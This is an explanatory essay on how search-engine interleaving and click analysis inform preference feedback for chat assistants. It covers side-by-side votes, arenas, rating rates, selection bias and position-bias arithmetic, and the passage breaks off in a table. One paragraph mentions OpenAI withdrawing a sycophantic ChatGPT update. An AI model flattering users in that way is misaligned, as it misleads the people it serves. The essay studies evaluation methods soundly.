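# What interleaving in web search teaches about preference feedback on language-model responses

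## How does interleaving compare two search rankers?

A search engine's ranker orders documents in response to a query. Interleaving merges the results of two rankers into one list, shows it to people using the search engine, and infers from their clicks which ranker they prefer. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used an early form of the method to test his own ranker against Google. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes a version for Airbnb, the lodging marketplace.

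Companies that offer chat assistants built on language models now face a similar task. They ask users which of two responses is better, put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under responses, and log what users do next. Search researchers have spent over two decades learning to interpret such signals, mostly clicks. How much of what they learned applies to chat assistants depends on how their method works and on the assumptions behind it.

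### Why search engines turned to clicks

The older way to test a ranker relies on judges, who read documents and mark how relevant each one is to a query. A ranker does well if it puts the relevant documents near the top. This is slow and expensive, and the judges are not the people who searched. A judge who reads the query "jaguar" has to guess whether the searcher wanted the cat or the car. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims make the same criticisms in a 2008 paper, excerpted in the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), and add that usage data costs almost nothing, arrives in real time and reflects what users themselves value.

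Explicit feedback is a judgment that the user gives knowingly, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses. Joachims wrote that search users are rarely willing to give it. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the operator reads as a judgment, such as clicking, copying a passage, rephrasing a request or leaving. Users supply it in huge quantities without extra effort, but the operator has to work out what it means.

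Averaging the positions of clicked links is a bad way to compare rankers. Joachims cites data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, which ran three ranking methods over about 1,400 queries. People who judged the results found that the methods differed substantially in quality, but the average position of the clicked links was nearly the same for all three: 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, with margins of error of about one position. Joachims's explanation is that users look at the first ten or so links and click on the most promising ones, even if the whole list is poor.

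Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, produced this effect deliberately. They tracked students' eye movements as the students answered questions using Google, and secretly reversed the order of the results for some of them. Judges had ranked the links on each page by how promising they looked, with 1 as the best. Students who saw the reversed order still clicked, but on worse links, with an average rank of 3.27 compared with 2.67 in the normal order (counting only clicks in the top five positions). This phase of the study yielded usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students, though the difference was statistically significant. What a click indicates about a link's quality therefore depends on the other links on the page and on the link's position, since users favour links near the top independently of their quality.

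The number of clicks per query is also hard to interpret. It fell from 0.80 to 0.64 under the reversed order, which suggests poor results. But a better ranker could also lower it by putting the answer behind the first link, so that the user doesn't need to click a second.

Clicks are poor grades of individual links, but the same study found that they work much better as comparisons between links. Suppose a user clicks on links 1, 3 and 5. People scan mostly from top to bottom, so this user probably saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking on link 3. That suggests link 3 looked better than link 2, though not necessarily that link 3 is good. Joachims and colleagues extracted such pairs from the students' clicks and checked them against the judges' preferences. The two agreed in 80.8% of cases, where chance would give 50% and two judges agreed with each other in 89.5%.

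### Two rankers in front of one user

Engineers usually test a change in a live product with an A/B test, which shows each version to a separate random group of users and compares the groups' averages. For example, they might give one group ranker A and the other ranker B, then compare clicks per query. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but each user sees only one ranker, so the engineers still have to interpret click counts as grades.

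Interleaving shows the same user results from both rankers, for the same query and at the same time. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval from User Interactions* (2014) calls this a controlled within-subject experiment. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims took the idea from taste tests, where people find it hard to score a drink on a scale but much easier to choose between two. The method needs users to recognize the better of two alternatives side by side, but their behaviour doesn't have to track quality on a fixed scale. In their data, none of the absolute measures gave reliable results at the available sample size, while the paired comparisons were consistent and mostly significant. *Online Search Evaluation with Interleaving* (Radlinski, 2015) describes interleaving as sensitive, meaning that it needs little data to detect a given difference in quality.

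### Team-draft interleaving, step by step

The earlier form, balanced interleaving (Joachims, 2002 and 2003), merges the two lists so that, however far down the user reads, they have seen the same number of top results from each ranker, give or take one.

Team-draft interleaving merges two rankers' results the way two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first. That ranker adds its highest-ranked result that is not yet on the merged list, and then the other ranker does the same. The system records which ranker added each result and credits that ranker when the user clicks the result. The ranker with more credited clicks wins that query.

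Suppose, for example, that the query is "bread won't rise" and the page has room for four results. Ranker A returns a recipe site, a baking forum, a cooking video and an encyclopedia entry, in that order. Ranker B returns the baking forum, a flour maker's guide, the recipe site and a bookshop.

In the first round, A wins the coin toss and adds the recipe site, then B adds the baking forum. In the second round, B wins the toss. The forum is already on the list, so B adds the flour maker's guide. A's next result is also the forum, so A skips it and adds the cooking video. The user sees four ordinary links and clicks on two of them.

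| Position | Result | Added by | Clicked | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recipe site | A | no | |
| 2 | Baking forum | B | yes | B |
| 3 | Flour maker's guide | B | yes | B |
| 4 | Cooking video | A | no | |

B wins this query by two clicks to none. The forum was also on A's list, but B ranked it higher and picked it first, so the click on it counts for B.

The coin tosses could have produced four equally likely pages from these two lists. On every page, A would have added the recipe site and the video, and B the forum and the guide. Only the order would differ, with the recipe site on top half the time and the forum on top the other half. A user who always clicks the top link would therefore credit each ranker half the time, so over many searches such users favour neither. When both rankers put the same document first, the coin decides which of them gets credit for it, so clicks on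 that document also even out. Airbnb's design keeps this symmetry by giving each ranker an equal chance of going first, and so an equal chance of placing its listings in any position.

The simplest way to score an interleaved comparison is to give each click one point, but there are other ways. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012), by Chapelle and colleagues, draws on data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific literature, and shows how to learn a weighting of clicks that makes the method more sensitive. Airbnb's engineers had to devise their own way of assigning credit because the company targets conversions rather than clicks, and its users rarely make transactions.

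### From single queries to a verdict

One query settles very little, since the user may have misread a link or clicked by accident. The evidence is in the total. Chapelle and colleagues sum it up in one number:

(wins of A + half the ties) ÷ (wins of A + wins of B + ties) − 0.5

Zero means that users show no preference. The number is 0.5 if A wins every comparison and −0.5 if B does. If A wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 30%, its wins plus half the ties make 55%. Subtracting 50% gives a preference for A of 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

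The win rate is the share of decisive comparisons that one system wins, here 40 out of 70, or 57%. It ignores ties, whereas the summary statistic shrinks as ties become more common. If A won 4% of comparisons, lost 3% and tied the other 93%, its win rate would still be 57%, but the summary statistic would drop to half a percentage point. Neither figure measures how much better A is, because a ranker that is slightly but visibly better on every query could win nearly all of them.

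Joachims's test against Google illustrates how queries without clicks affect the statistic. His ranker had learned from the clicks of about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund, and the same group then used it through a search page that merged its results with a rival's. Over 88 queries against Google, users clicked more on the learned ranker's results on 29 queries and more on Google's on 13. They split their clicks evenly on 27 queries and clicked on nothing in the remaining 19. The statistic is 9.1 points in favour of the learned ranker if the 19 count as ties, and 11.6 if they are left out. The win rate is 69% either way. Joachims used a sign test, which uses only the 29 wins and 13 losses, and found the difference significant at the 95% level. He claimed only that his ranker was better for this group of users. The data don't support a broader claim, because the ranker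 had learned from the same group that then judged it.

The experimenters also have to decide what counts as one comparison. In the Dortmund test, each query counted as one, so a person who searched fifty times contributed fifty comparisons. Airbnb instead counts each user once, though its engineers note that the search request would also work as the unit.

### The four design rules

A merged list can mislead if it is badly made. Chapelle and colleagues take four rules for a sound comparison from Joachims's 2003 paper on the method:

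- The user does not know which system is which. In the Dortmund test every link had the same layout whichever ranker had proposed it, so nobody could click on Google's links out of habit or loyalty.
- Biases unrelated to quality cancel. Users go on favouring the top of the page, and the coin toss does nothing to stop them. It spreads the advantage evenly over the two rankers.
- The experience is barely changed. The user types a query and gets a page of links, as on any other day, and nobody interrupts to ask for an opinion. What the test records is therefore ordinary searching.
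- Clicks reflect preference. If people clicked for reasons that had nothing to do with which result they wanted, the credits would add up to nothing useful.

A properly built interleaving test hides which ranker supplied each link, cancels position bias between the rankers, and keeps the results page familiar. Random assignment can't ensure that clicks reflect preference, however, because that depends on how people behave. In 2002 Joachims stated the assumption that users click at least slightly more often on a more relevant link than on a less relevant one, and that nothing else about the two rankers' links influences the choice. A slight difference is enough because, with enough queries, it shows up in the total.

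The eye-tracking study gives this assumption decent support but also shows a weakness. A searcher clicks after reading a title and a short extract, before seeing the page itself. Joachims and colleagues found that their click-derived pairs agreed with judgments of the extracts 83.1% of the time and with judgments of the full pages 78.2% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant in a sample of that size, but agreement also dropped for most of their other ways of deriving pairs. A drop would be expected if some extracts make their pages look better than they are. The ranker that added such a page still gets credit for the click.

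### The same inference for language models

Joachims also used clicks to train his ranker. He took preferences such as "link 3 looked better than link 2" from 260 queries and fitted the ranker so that, as far as possible, the preferred document in each pair got the higher score. Developers of language models do something similar with a reward model, which learns from recorded feedback to predict which response people will prefer and gives each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. In both cases, a mistake in interpreting the feedback can carry over from the comparison into the trained system.

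Language-model users have a conversation instead of browsing a page of links, and their feedback includes explicit choices that search users seldom made. In both settings, the problem is to infer which of two systems is better from what users do in a live product.

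## How do language-model products collect feedback, and why can they not merge two responses?

Interleaving works because a page of search results is made up of separate links. A link means the same thing in second place as in fourth, and a user can click on it and ignore the rest, so each click clearly belongs to one link. This assumes that the value of a list can be divided among its items, so that the experimenter can credit each one separately.

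Even in search the assumption is only roughly true, since a link's chance of being clicked also depends on its position and the other links shown. An interleaved test still works because both rankers' links compete on the same page under the same conditions.

A written response can't be split this way. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant why their bread won't rise. Model A's response is that the yeast is probably dead, with instructions to test it in warm water and start again if it doesn't foam. Model B's response is that the kitchen is too cold and the dough needs another hour near the oven. Alternating their sentences would produce advice both to start again and to wait. The combined text came from neither model, so a user who disliked it would be objecting to the merger. If the user instead wrote "thanks, that worked", nobody could tell which model's advice had helped.

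Cutting the responses into larger pieces doesn't help much, because a paragraph relies on terms from the previous one, and a function in a program calls other functions by name. A third model could rewrite both responses into one coherent text, but the feedback would then partly measure the third model's editing.

Language-model products can still use one part of interleaving, the comparison within one user. In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. This is in effect a merged list of two items, each a complete response. Unlike in an A/B test, the same person judges both responses to the same request at the same moment. This takes more reading time than interleaving does, because a searcher scans titles and short extracts while a chat user has two whole texts to read.

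### What the products do instead

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update in spring 2025, describes how the company tests models before release. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test and evaluates it using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and their usage patterns. It has also used thumbs ratings for training, since the April 2025 update added a reward signal based on them. OpenAI does not say there whether it also trains models on side-by-side choices.

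The side-by-side question appears during ordinary use. One user quotes it in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Stupid Feature*: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, by another user, Ibrahim, describes a variant in which ChatGPT asks whether a second reply is better than the first, worse, or the same. In AI Studio, Google's site for trying out Gemini models, users occasionally see two responses to their prompt and choose one. Google says this helps it understand which outputs people find most helpful. That explanation describes evaluation but doesn't rule out training.

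In Meta's assistant, a user can instead press and hold a response to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these hearts implicit signals, but users give them knowingly, so they are explicit feedback in the sense used here. The Meta team trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. They used its scores to estimate how a new model would fare with users, and as one of three rewards in training, alongside helpfulness and safety.

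Microsoft's design guidance for AI products recommends rating buttons like these where a system's outputs are separate items that people can rate individually, and lists evaluation and training as their two purposes. In chat, the separate item is the whole response, so a thumbs-down on six paragraphs of baking advice doesn't show which paragraph was wrong.

Public arenas are websites where people compare models. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes another, run by the French government. A visitor to that site ticks a box consenting to reuse of the data and types any prompt. Two anonymous models respond side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation with both. The visitor can react to individual messages or vote for one of the two conversations as a whole. The site reveals the models' names only after that,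 with an estimate of the electricity each response used.

Between October 2024 and February 2026, compar:IA collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. It turns the votes into a leaderboard with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. The formula gives each language model a score *s* and sets the chance that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))), so equal scores mean an even chance. The scores are chosen to best match all the votes.

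The project also aims to supply training data in French, and it publishes its conversations, votes and reactions for others to use. However, 29 of the 104 models on offer are proprietary, and their licences restrict the use of their responses to analysis and evaluation. The team surveyed people who had asked for the data. Of the 25 who answered, 32% had used it mostly for training and 20% mostly for evaluation.

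Writing tools and code editors can collect a choice without asking a question. *Sending Feedback*, a documentation page from the language-model company Cohere, gives the example of a user who wants a polite reply to an email. The tool offers two drafts, the user accepts one, and the software records that draft as preferred. Copilot Arena collects choices between pairs of code completions in the same way to rank models. Reward models usually learn from the same kind of record, a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response.

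Finally, operators keep logs of conversations. Users who dislike a response often say so in their next message, by correcting it or asking again. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found that, late in long conversations, more than half of the turns contained such feedback. OpenAI uses such records for evaluation when it looks at "usage patterns". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used them for training. They took responses that had drawn complaints, had the model write new ones, and trained it to prefer the new to the old. They report better benchmark scores, whereas Liu and colleagues report mixed results from training on what users said.

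### Reading everything twice

Chapelle and colleagues considered showing searchers two rankings side by side but rejected the idea because it changes the search experience. It breaks the third of their four design rules by asking searchers to judge the rankings.

The objection is stronger in chat. Someone who has read one good response about bread already has what they came for, and the second response mostly repeats it. Grading the two responses is extra work, which judges were paid to do in the older way of testing rankers.

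People also read differently when there are two responses. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recruited paid workers to question language models about topics from Wikipedia, and tracked their gaze by webcam. Workers who saw a single response finished it early and had time to reread parts of it. Those who saw a pair read the left response quickly and the right one more slowly. The study required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and excluded those who had looked at too little of the text. ChatGPT's users don't have to meet these requirements, so they may well read less of each response than these workers did.

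In another post on OpenAI's forum, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user who wants to help improve ChatGPT objects that comparisons interrupt detailed work and that the narrow boxes cut off complex answers and force the reader to scroll. This is one person's experience, but researchers also worry about interrupting users. Liu and colleagues turned to conversation logs because asking users directly can be disruptive, and Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment on recommender systems as evidence that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction.

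Operators can interrupt fewer users by rarely asking for comparisons, but each comparison they collect still comes from someone who was interrupted. Arenas avoid the interruption because their visitors come to compare models, but this also means that a visit isn't ordinary use. Accepted drafts, thumbs and logs come closest to satisfying the rule. A writing tool that normally offers two drafts can record the user's choice without changing anything, and thumbs and logs require no extra reading. However, thumbs and logs don't provide paired comparisons, so the operator is left with an ordinary A/B test.

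Chat products can satisfy the other three rules more easily, though not completely. The first is that users shouldn't know which system is which. compar:IA hides the models' names until after the vote, but users can sometimes recognize a model by its writing. Arena faced this problem in 2025 when it opened a section for models that search the web. Each provider had its own way of formatting citations, which a regular visitor could learn to recognize, so Arena displayed some responses in the provider's format and others in a standard one. The rankings barely changed. Length is harder to disguise, and one of Google's models wrote responses nearly twice as long as most of its rivals'. A search page can give every link the same layout, but a chat product would have to rewrite the responses to make them look equally uniform.

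The second rule is that biases unrelated to quality should cancel out. A coin toss can decide which response goes on the left, just as it decides which ranker picks first in interleaving, so neither model gets the better position more often.

The fourth rule is that the recorded action should reflect a preference. Chat has one advantage over search here, because a searcher has to judge a page by its extract, while a chat user choosing between responses can read the responses themselves.

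Asking users to compare two responses causes problems when they have no preference. *Stupid Feature* describes getting two answers that differed only in the capitalization of a word. It also describes times when both answers were wrong and ChatGPT still asked which was better. Ibrahim sometimes had to rate a second reply against a first that had failed to load. In search, a user who finds nothing worth clicking leaves without clicking, and the experimenter records a tie or nothing at all.

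If users who see no difference between two responses choose at random, forcing them to choose does little damage to the ranking of the two models. Each model gets its wins plus about half the ties, which is how Chapelle and colleagues' summary statistic counts ties anyway. But the operator can't tell how many ties there were or what caused them, because a choice between two excellent responses is recorded the same way as a choice between two useless ones.

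### Who answers, and how often

In Joachims's test against Google, users clicked on something in 69 of the 88 queries, or 78%. For thumbs on chatbot responses, Chang and colleagues give a much lower figure, only 1–3% of users, and cite Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did not measure this themselves. They cite a May 2024 post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the blog of Nebuly, a company that helps other companies collect feedback on language models.

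Two academic papers rely on a blog post by a vendor, Nebuly, that is more than two years old, and Nebuly has since given a different number. AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), which announces a talk by Nebuly's Terence Brown, puts the share of users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at less than 1%. The safest reading is that few users do. Getting the number for a particular product requires counting that product's users who give this feedback.

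They should also be clear about whether they are counting users or messages. The 1–3% is a share of users, so it includes anyone who pressed a button once, even if they left hundreds of other responses unrated. The share of messages that get rated will usually be much smaller. Han and colleagues measured it for Meta's hearts and found them on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, or around a thousand per million.

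Wang and colleagues expect the few users who rate responses to differ from the many who don't, since people who bother to rate a response often have extreme opinions of it. That would make the low rate a bigger problem. The requests that get feedback differ from the rest too. Meta's hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, where users often give one as a warm way of saying goodbye. Han and colleagues also noticed that users seldom react positively when the assistant refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse, so their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores.

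Arenas get far more votes relative to their traffic, because visitors come to vote, but the visitors select themselves. compar:IA is popular in schools and universities. A national platform for digital skills has included it in a course on AI, and the project expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Science, technology and education already account for about 32% of prompts. Termignon and colleagues take the absence of payment or rankings for users as a sign that the data reflect spontaneous public interest, but this fits poorly with classroom use, where a teacher may have set the exercise. They warn that the choice of prompts, the population of users and self-selection all influence the leaderboard, which they call indicative rather than definitive.

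When some users are more likely to answer than others, the model that most users prefer can lose the comparison. Suppose 10,000 users of a chat assistant each see one side-by-side comparison between models A and B, which they can ignore. Of these, 2,000 are heavy users, who tend to like A's long and thorough responses. The other 8,000 use the assistant occasionally and tend to prefer B's short ones. Heavy users are ten times as likely to answer.

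| Group | Users | Would prefer A | Share who vote | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2,000 | 70% | 10% | 140 | 60 |
| Occasional users | 8,000 | 40% | 1% | 32 | 48 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 46% | 2.8% | 172 | 108 |

A wins 172 of the 280 votes, a win rate of 61%, but only 46% of all users would prefer A, so B would serve most people better. A significance test would not reveal the error, because a gap this wide would occur less than once in a thousand tests if voters were indifferent. Collecting ten times as many votes would leave the win rate at 61% and make the wrong answer look more certain.

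The operator can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of users instead of its share of votes. In the example, 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, the true figure. This works only if the operator knows each voter's group and the voters in each group resemble its non-voters. A company with user accounts can at least attempt it. compar:IA requires no account and stores little about its visitors, which protects their privacy and makes it easy to take part, but gives the operator little information for weighting the votes.

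Random assignment in an A/B test removes only part of the problem. Both groups will contain the same mix of people who press feedback buttons and people who don't, so a difference in thumbs between them is a real effect of the model, but only on the people who press buttons. A new model can also change how many people react. A chattier one might get more hearts from users who liked the old one just as much but didn't react to it.

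Developers have to decide what a missing rating means. A tally of side-by-side votes leaves out everyone who didn't vote, whereas Han and colleagues counted every response without a heart as a negative example when they trained their reward model. Since only one message in a thousand received a heart, most of those negatives must be responses that users didn't bother to rate, including many good ones. The reward model can still learn which kinds of response get hearts more often, but its score predicts how users react and reflects quality only indirectly.

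Every user leaves a log, but most conversations contain no clear verdict. Of the 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used, about 12% were labelled "dissatisfied" and 5% "satisfied", which leaves over 80% with neither label. GPT-4 assigned the labels, using criteria it had worked out from conversations that users had rated with thumbs. If the users who give ratings express pleasure or annoyance in unusual ways, the criteria may miss signs of these feelings in everyone else.

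### Where merging is still possible

Some of a chat assistant's output comes in separate items, which a team could interleave in the original sense. Neither Arena nor Chang and colleagues tried this, so the argument for it is based on what the method requires.

Interleaving best suits lists of short suggestions, such as the follow-up questions, email subject lines, or variable names an assistant might offer. Each suggestion stands alone and the user picks one, so team-draft interleaving could fill the list from two models and credit the model that supplied the chosen item. Each model has to rank its suggestions, as a search ranker already does. The software also has to decide when two suggestions are the same. Search engines can compare web addresses, but "Why is my dough sticky?" and "What makes dough sticky?" are the same suggestion in different words. If both appear on the list, they take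 up two places and split the clicks.

Retrieved sources could also be interleaved. Many assistants answer a question by searching the web and writing a response that cites what they find. A ranker orders the search results, and team-draft interleaving could merge the results of two rankers into one list. The same language model would write a response from that list, and the software would credit a ranker whenever one of its sources proved useful. If the model favours sources near the top of the list, the coin toss would spread that advantage evenly between the rankers. This test can compare the two rankers but not two language models, because only one model writes the response.

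The hard part is deciding what counts as useful. One option is to credit a ranker each time the response cites one of its sources. That yields plenty of data, but the credit then depends on what the language model cites, not on what users do. The other is to count users' clicks on the citations. Chang and colleagues point out that people seldom click on links in a chatbot's response, and that it is unclear what a click means. A reader may follow a citation out of interest or because the sentence looked wrong. A good source can also get no clicks because it made the response so complete that nobody needs to open it.

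Votes on whole responses are a poor substitute for feedback on their parts. Arena tried to infer from about 7,000 votes on its web-searching models which features made a response win. Longer responses and those with more citations did better, and citing YouTube or community sites such as Reddit also seemed to help. When Arena put all these features into one statistical model, only length and the number of citations still had a significant effect. The votes couldn't establish whether the kind of source mattered, and crediting individual sources would be even harder.

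A third possibility is to alternate models within a conversation, with A taking one turn and B the next. The user reads only one response at a time, so the experience changes less than in a side-by-side comparison. But turns aren't separate items either, because B's response builds on what A wrote. If A makes a mistake and B corrects it, the user's thanks go to B, although a conversation with B alone might never have contained the mistake.

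The order of responses also affects which one people prefer. Some of the workers in Chang and colleagues' study saw one response at a time and said whether they preferred it to the one before. The same model wrote all the responses on a topic, yet 70% of the workers' judgments favoured the latest one. If two models alternated, the one that responded last would start with a large advantage. Randomly choosing which model goes first would even this out over many conversations, as it does for rankers, but it would not separate the two models' contributions within a single conversation.

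## How much does a response's position sway the choice?

Randomizing the order of the responses keeps position from favoring either model. But if most users choose whichever response comes first, most votes carry little information about quality, and the operator needs many more votes. Search researchers were the first to measure the influence of position and to look for its cause.

### What students looked at and what they clicked

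In their eye-tracking study, Joachims and colleagues recorded how 29 students read Google's normal pages before reversing any results. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, usually both within their first few glances, but they clicked on the first far more often.

Either Google had usually put the better result first, or the students preferred the first link because it was first. To find out which, the researchers reversed the order of the results for some students and swapped only the top two for others. The table counts the results pages on which a student clicked on one of the top two results but not the other.

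| First link, according to the judges | Google's order: clicks on first / second | Swapped order: clicks on first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the second | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| Worse than the second | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |
| Equally good | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |

With the swapped order, students chose the better link 15 times out of 16 when it came first, but only 7 times out of 17 when it came second. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer account of the study, put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 0.003. That figure is somewhat too low, because the test treats every click as independent and only a handful of students saw the swapped order.

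The bottom row comes closest to a choice between two equally good chat responses. Across both orders, students clicked on only the first link 20 times and on only the second 4 times, so they chose the first 83% of the time. With 24 choices, the true share could be from about 63% to 95%.

In 2005 the researchers concluded that students trusted Google to put the best result first, but by 2007 they offered this only as a conjecture. Many students probably clicked on the first link without comparing it with anything, which could also explain why they chose it. When students clicked on the first link, they had looked at the second beforehand in only 57% of cases, though the eye tracker missed some glances.

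### The examination model

Search researchers usually describe position bias with the examination model, which treats a click as two steps. The user has to look at a result and then find it relevant. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) gives the standard form:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(user finds that result relevant)

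Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first position and 30% at the fifth. If half of those who look at a result find it relevant and click on it, 45% of searchers will click on it in first place and 15% in fifth. Dividing each figure by the chance of looking gives 50% both times, which removes the effect of position. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses this correction to train rankers on clicks. The correction works only if people sometimes look at every position, because clicks can't show what people think of a result that nobody saw.

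The swapped results are hard to explain with this model, because if students looked at the top two links equally often, equally good links should have drawn equal clicks. One way to fix the model is to let position affect the second step too. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) assumes that people who have looked at a highly ranked result may click on it against their own preference because they trust the ranking. The chance of a click is then α × P(relevant) + β, where α and β depend on the position. The paper cites experiments in which this version was more accurate than the model without trust.

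The chance that a user looks at a result can also vary between searches, even at the same position. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) replaces the single chance for each position with one that also depends on the query's context.

Another possibility is that people stop once they find something good, so whether they look at the second result depends on how good the first one is. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell et al. (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine to test four explanations of position bias. The cascade model, in which searchers read from the top and stop at the first result worth clicking, predicted clicks better than models based on position alone.

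All of these mechanisms could affect a user's choice between two chat responses. But the formula doesn't carry over directly, because a user can click several links on a results page but makes only one choice in a side-by-side comparison. Users can also read part of a response, so whether they looked at it is no longer a yes-or-no question.

### Copilot Arena

The largest position effect measured in a language-model product comes from a study of programmers. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a developer pauses, the extension shows two possible continuations of the code, written by different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. A developer who wants neither keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, and the extension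 served over 4.5 million suggestions, which is fewer than three votes per thousand suggestions.

The software randomizes which model's completion appears on top. It also waits until both completions are ready before showing either, so a faster model's code doesn't appear first.

*Copilot Arena's Initial Leaderboard, Insights, and a New Prompting Method*, an earlier post by Chi, Chen and colleagues, covers over 10,000 votes cast between 16 October and 11 November 2024. Of the completions that users accepted, 82% were the top one. In the later paper, the figure is 86%. Because the order was random, this can't be due to better models appearing on top more often.

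The accept keys may have caused some of the position effect. Tab is one key and Shift+Tab is two, and programmers already know Tab as the key that accepts a suggestion in other tools. Chi and colleagues argue against the idea that users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median user took 7 seconds to choose, which suggested to them that people were reading both completions.

Seven seconds is too long for a reflex, but it is enough time to read only one short completion and accept it. The paper's breakdown of the times fits that explanation quite well. Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. When they accepted the bottom one, they took longer if the two completions were similar, as people would if they were looking for differences. When they accepted the top one, similarity made no difference to the time, perhaps because many of them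 never compared the two.

Tab always selected the top completion, so we can't use the votes to separate the effect of the key from the effect of reading order. Swapping the keys for a random half of users would separate the two effects.

These measurements come from 2024 models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in an unusual interface. The effect may differ with newer models. For instance, if the first completion is right more often, users have less reason to look at the second.

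### Newer measurements in chat

Position seems to matter much less when people compare whole chat responses side by side. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalized models, people ranked responses from several models shown in random order. If position had no effect, each of the four positions would have received about 25% of the top ranks. People slightly favoured positions further to the right, which the researchers suggest reflects how readers of left-to-right languages distribute their attention.

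The bias here favours the second response, not the first. Chang and colleagues found that people also read the two sides at different speeds. A team can't assume that its users will favour the first response, or that a figure measured in a code editor will hold in a chat window.

Simulated users can't replace people in measuring this effect. *PRISM-X* also had language models simulate users, and one version ranked the first response best in 44.9% of trials and the last response best in 7.2%. That version strongly favoured the first response, whereas people had a mild bias in the other direction.

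### What random order preserves and what it costs

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model can show how much damage position does. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), the Bradley–Terry model takes this form: the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their scores. To include position, add a constant *b* for being on top:

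log-odds of choosing the top response = *b* + (score of the top response − score of the bottom response)

If the top response wins 82% of the time when the two models are equally good, its odds of winning are 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6, and *b* is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 1.5. Copilot Arena's 82% comes from all pairs of models, including unequal ones, so the true *b* there is probably slightly higher.

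Now suppose that model A's score exceeds model B's by *d*. The log-odds that A wins are *d* + *b* when it is on top and *d* − *b* when it is at the bottom. If a coin toss decides the order, A's overall win rate is the average of its win probabilities in the two positions. When *d* is zero, that average is exactly 50%, however large *b* is. When *d* is positive, both probabilities rise and the average is above 50%, so the model with the higher score is still expected to win more often.

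However, position bias shrinks the margin of victory. A small change *d* in the log-odds changes a probability *p* by about *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*. Without position bias, *p* is near 0.5 and the change is 0.25 × *d*. When the top response wins 82% of votes, the change is 0.82 × 0.18 × *d*, or about 0.148 × *d*, in either position. Dividing 0.148 by 0.25 gives 0.59, so only 59% of a small margin remains. A model that would win 55% of votes without position bias wins just under 53% with it.

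A team needs more votes to detect a smaller margin. If it simply counts wins, the number of votes is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it needs 1 / 0.59², or about 2.9 times as many. If its analysis accounts for the order, it needs 1 / 0.59, or about 1.7 times as many.

Modelling the order helps because coin tosses don't come out exactly even. Over 1,000 comparisons, a coin puts A on top about 500 times, give or take 16. Moving A from the bottom to the top raises its chance of winning a comparison from 18% to 82%, so 16 extra appearances on top add about ten wins, or one percentage point of win rate. A plain count of wins includes this luck, but calculating A's win rate separately for each position and averaging the two removes it. When many language models are being compared, adding *b* to the Bradley–Terry model also removes it.

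Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting that the model with a true win rate of 55% is better, at the usual 5% significance level. Without position bias, the team would need about 780 votes. If voters chose the top response 82% of the time, it would need about 2,200 votes when ignoring the order of the responses, or 1,300 when modelling the order's effect.

The cost depends heavily on how strong the bias is:

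| Share won by the top response between equals | *b* | Remaining share of a small margin | Votes needed if order is ignored | Votes needed if order is modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 60% | 0.4 | 96% | 1.1× | 1.04× |
| 70% | 0.8 | 84% | 1.4× | 1.2× |
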